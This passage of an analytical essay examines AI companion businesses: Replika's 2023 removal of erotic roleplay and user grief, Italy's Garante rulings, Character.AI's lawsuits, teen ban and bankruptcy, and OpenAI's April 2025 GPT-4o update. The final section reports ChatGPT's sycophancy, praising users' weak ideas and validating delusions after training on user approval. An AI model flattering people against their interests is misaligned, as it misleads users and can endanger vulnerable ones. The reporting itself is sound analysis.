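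The researchers made two comparisons to check that the removal was responsible for the rise in negativity. To check for a seasonal pattern, they looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share fell by 1 percentage point. In 2023 it rose by 11 points, averaged day by day, a difference of 12 points that is not seasonal. To check whether users react badly to any update, they looked at Ask Replika, a feature that Luka introduced on June 15, 2023. The negative share fell by 4 points around that date, 15 points less than the change in February.

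The first comparison is convincing. The second is weaker, because Ask Replika added a feature while the February update removed one. Removing any popular feature might have caused an outcry, whether or not it involved intimacy. The news from Italy also broke on the dividing date, so some of the anger may have been about that. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this study cannot establish causation.

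Emotion-scoring software classified more posts as joyful after the removal, but many of these were jokes, sarcasm or tips for getting around the filter. Sadness was the most common emotion, at 43 posts a day, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically significant. Two of the researchers read 100 of the "sad" posts and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 blamed changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

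The evidence on mental health is thin. Even after the removal, fewer than 1 post in 150 contained any of the mental health phrases the researchers searched for, and refunds came up five times as often. Some posts were plainly serious. Of 100 posts about effects such as depression that the researchers read themselves, 34 explicitly described the writer's own struggles and 24 linked them to the loss of a Replika. The paper calls this result "deteriorated mental health", but a count of posts cannot show that anyone's health became worse. The update may have prompted people who were already unwell to write about it that month.

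### Identity discontinuity

Luka had blocked one kind of conversation, yet many users wrote as if someone had died or left them. De Freitas and colleagues explain this reaction by identity discontinuity, the users' sense that the companion they knew is gone and something else has replaced it.

The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person, which grew out of the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments. People give most weight to moral character and personality, and less to memories and desires. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases judge in a similar way. A Replika that starts turning the user away has changed in the traits people care about most, even if it keeps its name, face and stored facts about the user. Being rejected may make the change feel worse, and the researchers liken the update to a sudden divorce.

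Study 4 tested the idea in an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom thought of their chatbot as a friend and had no subscription. They imagined that the company had updated the app that day. Some read that their companion was unchanged, while others read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold toward them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original.

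| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to go back | Mourning with the option |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

When the chatbot turned cold, mourning rose by about 42 points, and the chance to go back reduced that increase by about 12 points. Legacy access, which lets existing users keep a version the company has replaced, therefore looks helpful but far from a full remedy. However, participants in the experiment only read that they could go back. Butterworth got the earlier version back, and his account suggests that a real restoration may work better. OpenAI had to consider legacy access in August 2025, when users objected to GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o.

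The option to return to the earlier version made people slightly sadder when nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the option made people suspect a hidden difference between the two versions.

The participants also rated how far the companion had stopped being the one they knew, and in a statistical analysis this rating accounted for nearly all the effect of coldness on mourning. That fits the theory, but people answered both sets of questions on the same page, so the analysis cannot show that feeling the companion was gone came before the mourning. The researchers had also planned to test whether an option to go back softens grief once a user feels that the companion is gone. The data better fitted a different account, in which the option makes users less likely to feel that way at all. The researchers disclose this change, but the second account still needs a new test.

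Study 5 tested whether an improvement can do the same damage. It put 302 companion app users into three groups. The first imagined no change, and the second imagined that their companion had become much better at understanding language. The third imagined that their companion could now talk with thousands more people and was "deeply in love" with over 600 others, an idea borrowed from the film *Her*. The second and third groups both agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

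Better language skills raised the sense of discontinuity from 18 to 46 out of 100, but mourning only from 14 to 21. The companion with 600 other lovers scored 57 for discontinuity and 40 for mourning. People can therefore feel that a companion has become someone else without grieving much. They seem to grieve when the new version is also worse for the relationship. The scores for the companion with other lovers may reflect jealousy more than a perceived change of identity, since a partner can be unfaithful and still be the same person.

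A company should expect some unease even after a good update, and real distress after one that makes the companion less affectionate. De Freitas and colleagues advise companies to test for continuity before releasing an update and to consider keeping old versions available. They add that avoiding this kind of change altogether is better still. That advice is hard to follow when a regulator objects to the affection itself.

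*Близость по запросу* (Кулецкая, 2026), a column for the Russian news outlet Kommersant, describes a study in *Psychology & Marketing* that analyzed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 American users. People who found their companion more caring rated their own well-being higher, but also worried more that they had no control over the relationship. The survey cannot show that caring replies improve well-being. The worry about control is reasonable, because Luka can change any user's companion overnight and has done so.

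### The Italian case after the order

Luka spent the spring of 2023 trying to bring Replika back to Italy. It told the Garante that it did not offer Replika to minors, although its September 2022 terms of service had allowed teenagers to use it with a parent's permission. It added a date-of-birth question to every registration page and a cooling-off period, so that a child who is turned away after giving a true date of birth cannot try again with a false one for 24 hours.

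In June, Luka went further and offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. They would get a free version of Replika and a paid one that was romantic but not sexual. According to Garante privacy, the company argued that charging for romance would serve as an age check, because customers would have to enter payment card details.

Luka may have put romance behind a paywall in 2020 for the same reason. But it made this argument three years later, in a letter to a regulator it needed to persuade, so the letter is weak evidence of its thinking in 2020. A paywall is also not a strong safeguard, since many teenagers have a bank card or can borrow one.

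On June 22, 2023, the Garante suspended its order on six conditions:

- Luka must show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register.
- It must put an age question on all its registration pages.
- It must add the cooling-off period.
- It must give users a simple way to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use.
- It must submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, which could include software that looks for signs of a minor in the conversation.
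- It must submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that Replika does not repeat them.

These conditions did not change the product's purpose. Adults in Italy could still have a Replika as a romantic partner, and Luka did not have to make the chatbot less sexual with them. Luka had offered stricter terms than the regulator set. In July, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions and that the measures would apply in Italy once it reopened the service there.

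Almost two years later, the authority fined Luka €5 million for failings that dated from February 2, 2023, according to its press release of May 19, 2025, Garante privacy's *AI*. Luka had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added age checks, but technical tests showed that they were still deficient in several respects. The notice from the EU's data protection board, EDPB's *AI*, lists breaches of six articles of the GDPR, including those on transparency and on building data protection into a product's design.

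The fine is a quarter of the €20 million maximum, but it is still large for Luka, at roughly a fifth of what the research firm Sacra estimates Replika earns in a year. Luka has challenged the decision in court. The Garante has opened a second investigation, into how Luka developed and trained the language model behind Replika. It has asked Luka for its risk assessments, and has also asked what kinds of personal data it used and what steps, if any, it took to anonymize the data.

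That second investigation may matter more for what companion chatbots are for. The first case dealt with who could use Replika and what Luka told them, while an inquiry into training could cover how the chatbot's behavior is shaped, including the use of people's reactions to adjust its replies.

### What Replika offers in 2026

Kuyda no longer runs Replika. Dmytro Klochko has been its chief executive since 2025, according to Replika's website. Kuyda is now at Wabi, which has a new assistant that helps groups organize their plans. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reported in October 2026 that she had opened the assistant to the public.

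Replika's maker now calls it "the AI friend to do life with" on its website and describes it as a complement to human relationships, not a replacement for them. In 2026 the company launched Replika 2.0, the first complete rebuild of the platform, with lifelike 3D avatars, video calls and a new memory system. The company claims more than 42 million users, which must include many people who have stopped using the app.

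Replika's listing in Apple's store, under Health & Fitness with an 18+ rating, advertises gentle nudges to get back in touch with a friend, start a hobby or take a walk instead of scrolling. It does not mention romance. If those nudges reflect the app's real purpose, engagement would be a poor measure of its success, because a nudge that works sends the user away from the app.

In a help center article still online in September 2026, Replika asks new users whether they want a "virtual girlfriend or boyfriend", a friend or a mentor. The article also offers help with tracking moods, learning coping skills and calming anxiety, in almost the same words that the Garante cited against the company in 2023. Another help page lists the benefits of subscribing, with "Romantic Partner" status first and unblurred messages and photos, including romantic selfies, second. This implies that free users receive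 blurred messages and photos, which would advertise the subscription inside the conversation.

It is less clear how sexual a Replika can now be. Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) reports that the company says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence. The selfies and the partner setting show that these limits are far from removing romance.

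The biggest change is in what the company charges for. The directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, which draws on Replika's own pages as of December 3, 2026, lists a Plus plan at $79.99 a year and a Max plan at $89.99. Plus costs about 14% more than the annual subscription did in 2023. Basic conversation used to be free, but unlimited chat is now a feature of Plus.

People who want only a friend therefore also have to pay if they want to talk for long. This gives Replika income that does not depend on selling romance, and it limits how much a free user can cost in computing. It also means charging lonely people for the conversations that Kuyda once described as the whole point of Replika. The company still sells romance, and the page that lists these prices has "AI girlfriend" in its address.

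## Character.AI: character chat, subscriptions and limits on minors

Character.AI lets users write characters and publish them for anyone to talk to, whereas Replika gave each user one companion and later charged for romance with it. Character.AI has tried to keep sexual content out. It drew a much larger audience than Replika, much of it young, but earned far less per user. From October 2024 it faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children.

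### A product for whatever people wanted

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas worked on LaMDA, Google's model for open-ended conversation, before founding Character Technologies in November 2021. They opened the beta of the company's product, Character.AI, to the public on September 16, 2022. Users created characters by describing a personality, writing a greeting and adding sample dialogue. The characters included imitation celebrities, fictional figures, writing helpers and narrators for text adventure games. Users could also rate each reply from one to four stars. The ratings mostly shaped that character but had some effect on others.

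Shazeer did not tie the product to any particular use. In January 2023 he compared the work to alchemy and said he enjoyed being able to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". In April he said large companies worried about launching products that could say anything, and that a startup could move faster. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a complaint against the company and both founders, quotes these interviews as admissions of recklessness. They are also good evidence that the founders thought the product's purpose was largely up to its users.

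Kentucky also alleges that the founders launched before anyone had finished the safety work they had endorsed in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA. However, the complaint's account of their departure from Google is confused. Kentucky says they left after a June 2022 public controversy over whether LaMDA was sentient, but also says they founded their company in 2021.

Later descriptions were a little more specific. In November 2025 the company's "About" page invited people to "connect, learn, and tell stories". By October 2026 it was describing itself in court as an AI entertainment platform. This suited the business, because entertainment covers almost anything users enjoy and makes a long session look like a success.

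### The filter and the first subscription

Character.AI did not allow erotic roleplay. During the beta it began filtering sexual replies, and users petitioned the company to remove the filter. The company kept the filter, and some of those users moved to rival sites.

Subscription income does not easily explain the filter, since Replika was already charging for the sexual content that Character.AI blocked. The filter may have helped the company raise $150 million from investors in March 2023, at a valuation of about $1 billion, or release its app that May on Apple's and Google's stores, which restrict sexual content. Whether either mattered to the decision is a guess. Several lawsuits describe sexual conversations with children, so if their claims are true, the filter also let a good deal through.

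Character.AI launched its paid tier, c.ai+, on May 11, 2023, at $9.99 a month. Subscribers got faster replies and skipped the waiting rooms that appeared when the site was busy. The Pennsylvania Department of State described the plan similarly when it sued the company three years later. Voice calls also became a paid feature, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Luka had charged users to have a chatbot as a partner rather than a friend, whereas Character.AI mainly charged for faster access to the same characters.

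### The Google deal, cheaper models and advertising

In August 2024 Google hired both of Character.AI's founders and took a non-exclusive license to the company's technology. *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, a 2025 trade-press article, describes the remaining company as a 70-person startup owned by its employees.

The company then stopped building its own models. Sacra says it turned to open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others. Colin Adams, who was chief executive when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, gave the reason in a declaration to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's account of that declaration, in which Adams wrote that adapting open models and renting cheaper chips had reduced the company's losses. This goes some way to explaining the newer models that users complained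 about so bitterly. (A cheaper model need not be a worse one, of course.)

Karandeep Anand, who ran Character.AI in 2025, added a social feed of users' videos and brought in advertisers such as Yelp and Webtoon. According to Adams, in-app advertising began in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Rijo reported that monthly advertising income rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million over 13 months.

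The feed made commercial sense even apart from the advertisements, because thousands of people can watch one user's video, while the company has to compute every chat reply for a single reader. Advertising also now brought in some money from free users' long sessions.

### How many people used it, and for how long

Character.AI had 3.5 million daily visitors in January 2024, most of them aged 16 to 30. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024) estimated that people had downloaded the app 35 million times by October 2024. Monthly downloads jumped from about 1.1 million in the first half of the year to more than 4 million in the summer, which Appfigures took as a sign that many users were children. University students also have summers off, so the jump is only weak evidence of that.

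Character.AI had 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026), a Polish report on the bankruptcy, gives 12 million for October 2026. If the counts measure the same thing, the audience fell by 40%. They are 20 months apart, so they do not show how much of the fall came after the company stopped minors from chatting in November 2025.

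Estimates of time spent on Character.AI vary widely. Sacra's *Platforms vs Relationship-First Companion Apps* says users spent about 75 minutes a day on the service, or more than 37 hours a month. Sherwood News, using data from the traffic tracker Similarweb, reported that American visitors to the website came 26 times a month between August and October 2025 and stayed for 18 minutes each time, which is just under 8 hours a month. The difference is probably because people use the app more heavily than the website, or because Sacra's source averaged only over active days. Even the lower estimate is heavy use, six times as long as visitors spent on ChatGPT's website, where they came 13 times a month for about 6 minutes each time.

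### The lawsuits and the claim about engagement

In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued the company. Her son had died by suicide that February after a months-long emotional relationship with one of its characters. She alleged that the product lacked proper safeguards and used addictive design features to increase engagement. Two Texas families sued that December. Three more families, two in Colorado and one in New York, sued in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In December 2025 the family of an 11-year-old in Virginia also sued, saying the company had marketed the product as safe for minors, according to the legal news service Mealey's.

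Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, in the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state argues that the company designed characters, including some based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, to entice children, and that it put growth and future profits ahead of safety. Pennsylvania's narrower suit, from May 2026, concerns characters that presented themselves as licensed health professionals.

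The allegation about engagement matters most here because, if true, it means commercial pressure shaped how the chatbots behaved. Some of the evidence for it is poor. For example, Kentucky cites as marketing a line that characters are "good at pretending to be real", but the line comes from a help page for users who suspected that a human was typing the replies, so it was there to reassure them that nobody was.

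Sacra's description is more useful to the plaintiffs because its analysts, who write for investors and have no stake in the lawsuits, also say the product is built to maximize time spent. The evidence includes nothing like the A/B tests that Chai published.

The company's finances also complicate the claim. Even at $2.5 million a month, advertising covered little more than a third of what the company was spending on computing in 2026, so an extra hour of free chat probably lost money. Heavy use could still have paid off indirectly by making the company more valuable to investors. In 2025 it was looking for a buyer or new funding at a valuation of about $1 billion, which PYMNTS calculated was 33 times its annual revenue. Investors would pay that much for a large audience that keeps coming back rather than for current income, which is close to what Kentucky means by putting "future profits"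 first.

Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the Setzer case on that ground. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* says that courts treated the chatbot as a product, not protected speech, which overstates how settled the law is. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Setzer case and several others on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the design had caused harm, and the public lost its best chance to see what the company's staff had written about engagement.

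### The end of open-ended chat for minors

The company first tried to make chat safer for teenagers. In December 2024, two months after the Setzer suit and in the same month as the Texas one, it introduced a separate model for users under 18 and filtered both their messages and the characters' replies. It also began notifying users after an hour on the service and showing clearer warnings that characters were not real. It deleted some user-made characters, and some users complained that the remaining ones had become too restricted and had lost their personalities.

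On October 29, 2025, the company gave up on that approach. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that it would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18. The change took full effect on November 25. Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would not have affected someone who used the service for Sacra's average of 75 minutes.

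Minors kept their accounts and could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. A new feature called Stories let them choose characters and a scenario, then follow what happened between the characters. They could spend time with a favorite character this way, but could no longer confide in it. Kentucky objects that some of these stories are romantic or violent. That is a fair complaint about content, but it is a different problem from a child's private relationship with a chatbot.

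Enforcing the ban depends on knowing who is under 18. The company said it would use both its own age-estimation software and checks by outside firms. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the next day Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks. In January 2026 Kentucky alleged that children could get around the ban just by giving a false birthdate.

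Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the company had identified about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts as belonging to minors. That count leaves out children who passed as adults and children who use a parent's account. Anand said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use his account under his supervision.

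Sherwood News reported that many teenagers were upset at losing their chatbots. The research on Replika suggests that some of them would have felt they had lost someone they knew. But Character.AI handled the removal better than Luka had. It gave four weeks' notice, reduced access before ending it and left the old conversations readable, whereas Replika's users found out when their companions began rejecting them.

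The ban does not seem to have hurt advertising much. Advertising, the company's fastest-growing source of income, began in mid-2025 and grew fivefold in 13 months, a period that included the ban. It might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting.

### The chat styles and plans of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, Character.AI announced two new free models, which it calls chat styles, in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026). PipSqueak 3 is for general roleplay and replaced PipSqueak 2 as the default for new chats. ShortSqueak writes brief, casual replies, and the company recommended it to people who missed the feel of its early chat styles.

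The company seems to have learned from the reaction to PipSqueak 2. It tested the new styles with community members before release. Existing chats kept the style the user had chosen, and all users, including free ones, could still select PipSqueak 2 and an older style called Rawr from a "Legacy" menu. De Freitas and colleagues found that such legacy access softened the loss of a familiar companion.

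The same announcement introduced a cheaper subscription, c.ai lite, at $4.99 a month or $2.49 a week. Paying weekly for a year costs $129, more than a year of the full c.ai+ plan at $9.99 a month. Lite subscribers get a daily allowance of messages on the premium styles, then drop back to PipSqueak 3. They also get more memory, no banner advertisements and fewer full-screen ones. The full plan removes all advertisements and has no limit on premium chats.

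Character.AI still gives all users unlimited messages, which Replika now reserves for subscribers. In 2023, its first subscribers paid mainly to avoid a queue. Subscribers in 2026 pay for better writing, characters that remember more of what they have been told, and relief from advertisements that the company introduced. Memory is the feature most closely tied to companionship, because someone who wants a lasting relationship with a character has more reason to pay for it than someone who wants an evening's entertainment.

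### Why the money ran out

Two weeks later, on October 12, the company filed for bankruptcy protection. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but in the court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny, it put high costs first, followed by potential legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal problems.

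The figures in Adams's declaration support this. The table compares monthly averages for January through August 2026 with the company's record monthly income.

| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Income from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 |
| Computing | −7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits | −2.5 |
| Balance | −4.2 |

The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August. Even if all its spending beyond salaries and computing had been legal costs, which is certainly an overestimate, it would still have lost about $4 million a month without them.

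By then Character.AI had halved its computing costs from $13.8 million a month in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a year of computing would cost $166 million, more than the company raised in its 2023 funding round.

Subscriptions never came close to covering Character.AI's computing costs. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing for about 20 million users, or 50 cents each. At $9.99 a month, 5% of users would have had to subscribe to cover that. Subscription income peaked at $2.8 million a month, equivalent to about 280,000 people paying full price, or 1.4% of users, and was at times below $1 million. The filter may be part of the reason, since it blocked erotic roleplay, the feature that some of Replika's customers were most willing to pay for. But selling erotic roleplay on a service with so many minors would have brought far greater legal trouble.

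Character.AI told users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million for the app, brand and models. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bidder is a new company backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Dupré reported that Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret until the judge required it to be disclosed.

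Disney is paying $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology and plans to hire most of its staff. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove all its characters from the service.

Forty-two attorneys general had moved to block the sale because it could give the buyer children's private conversations. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer does not get the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

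### Income, legal risk and a new purpose for minors

The need to raise income or cut costs explains the subscription, the advertising, the in-app purchases and the switch to other companies' models. The evidence about the switch is unusually direct, because the chief executive told a court why the company made it. Legal risk is the best explanation for the separate model for teenagers and the ban on open-ended chat, since both followed lawsuits and addressed what the families had alleged. Neither explanation fits the sexual-content filter well, and the filter came before all of those lawsuits.

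The ban also had a commercial side. The company was looking for a buyer or new investors in 2025, and open-ended liability to injured children would have put off either. Legal risk can change a product well before a court orders anything, by making the company harder to sell or fund.

The ban removed Character.AI's original product for minors. The founders had offered open-ended conversation from the first day and were happy for people to use it as they liked, so the ban was not a return to storytelling, even though the company named the replacement Stories. Some of what remained for minors was new, and some came from the video feed, which the company had built earlier that year while trying to raise income. Children now come to Character.AI to watch and make things, while adults can still have the relationship that the company decided was too risky for a 17-year-old. Since September, adults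 have also been able to pay $4.99 a month for a character that remembers more about them.

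## ChatGPT in April 2025: user approval outweighs the tone reviewers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a demonstration of an AI assistant, and many people used it as a better search engine. By spring 2025, it was also telling some of them that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant. An update on April 25 made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that something was off, but the new version had done well with users.

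OpenAI published a technical account of the failure a week later, and two newspapers have since interviewed people who worked on the model. The evidence about how OpenAI chose its chatbot's behavior is therefore much better than the evidence for Replika or Character.AI, although OpenAI has not released the underlying data.

### How an assistant came to act like a friend

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. At the time, its researchers cared mostly about whether their demonstrations impressed people. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial, and some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, Turley was overseeing updates to ChatGPT, and the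 share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI defends this measure in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that it wants people to solve their problem and then get back to their lives, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

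Return visits are only a proxy for usefulness. They are a reasonable one for a tool, since someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet on Monday will probably be back on Tuesday, but a lonely person who returns every day for reassurance raises the figure just as much. OpenAI had some evidence of the problem. In fall 2024, its safety researchers worked with a team at MIT to analyze survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and to follow 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply talk to it more, but in either case a high return rate doesn't show that users are doing well.

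OpenAI was also training its models on what users liked. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 (OpenAI later set its retirement for February 13, 2026; Fortune, 2026). Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their preferences. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

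Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick one. They also brought a rise in daily users that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, Schechner and colleagues report, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

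In August 2024 OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it had updated GPT-4o to a version users "tend to prefer". It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem. So it was choosing versions partly on user preference without being able to say precisely what users preferred about them.

Some of ChatGPT's warmth was deliberate. Over the years Model Behavior, the team responsible for its tone, had turned it from a cautious robot into more of a warm, empathetic friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also mentions a leaked strategy paper from early January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction, among other things. We can learn little from this brief, secondhand description about what OpenAI did to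 the model.

Users also changed what ChatGPT was for. OpenAI later wrote that people had started asking it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The company had some reason to expect this, because its staff had argued in 2020 about Replika users who relied on their companions in the same way. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

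### The update called HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each using a slightly different method to improve its science, coding and intuition. They picked the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some ChatGPT users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

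The Model Behavior team then tried HH by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI had already told its models not to do this in the Model Spec, its published document on how they should behave.

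OpenAI released HH anyway, over April 24 and 25. In its release notes, the company described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. "More proactive" may be a euphemism for the eagerness that had worried Model Behavior. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late Sunday night, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

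The people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users and may not have been typical. The users in the A/B test had liked HH, and nothing published suggests that the average user changed their mind over the weekend. A flattering answer is less pleasant when thousands of people post theirs side by side and it becomes clear that ChatGPT flatters everyone.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released in late March, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than earlier versions at math, science and coding, and OpenAI could not easily restore an older tone without losing those gains. GG, which was less sycophantic than the update it replaced, became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

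Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including a California teenager who had signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork. HH was available to everyone for only about four days, so it cannot account for most of the cases, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect with ChatGPT's behavior throughout the spring and summer. It is also unclear from these cases how far any version caused a crisis that might have happened anyway, and OpenAI says this is still an open question.

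### OpenAI's technical account

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how that had happened.

To make a new version, OpenAI first trains a general language model to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt that OpenAI scores with several reward signals. OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, whereas Chai only chose among its chatbot's drafts. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

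The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what the primary signal measures or how it weighted the reward signals.

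In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can write either a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score is the primary score plus w times the approval score, where w is the weight the company gives approval.

| Invented example | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
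|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one when 0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.4w, where w is the weight on user approval and the primary signal has a weight of 1. The candid reply leads by 0.2 on the primary signal and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the flattering reply wins when w is above 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. At that threshold the primary signal still has two and a half times as much weight as approval, so approval can decide the outcome without being the main signal.

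With the same numbers, several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose three changes each favor flattery as much as an extra 0.15 of approval weight would. The candid reply still scores higher after any one of them, so an engineer who tested each change separately would approve all three. It also scores higher after any two, which add 0.30. All three add 0.45, and training then pushes the model toward flattery.

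Flattery also would not appear everywhere. On an arithmetic question, the correct answer would probably score highest on both signals, so their weighting would not matter. The signals conflict mostly when a person has a stake in the answer, as with a business plan, a poem or a quarrel with a sister. A company could therefore run many math and coding tests without noticing the flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests did not reveal the sycophancy. Its tests of chat behavior "generally looked good", and it did not require new versions to be tested for sycophancy before release. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A sycophancy test was possible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

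The A/B tests were positive, but the reviewers were uneasy. OpenAI decided to trust the users and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree on the main events, including that reviewers had doubts and OpenAI overrode them, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about the change in tone and style and some said the model felt "slightly off". Employees who spoke to the Times remember a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never went into a formal test report, but OpenAI's makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees' does.

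The Times also gives more detail than OpenAI about what counted in HH's favor. OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of positive signals from users who tried it. It said that it looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests, but didn't specify which patterns. Only the employees say that HH brought people back more often.

OpenAI's own statements are also inconsistent. On April 29 it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but on May 2 as an additional signal that the update had introduced. It may have used the clicks differently before, but a signal that was new in April cannot explain why GG was sycophantic in March. Training on side-by-side preferences, which Schechner and colleagues trace back to the first versions of GPT-4o, is a more likely reason. In its post-mortem, OpenAI mentions such comparisons only as something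 it looks at in A/B tests. It also says that the rollback gave users "more balanced responses", which was true in comparison with HH.

### Training on approval and choosing on retention

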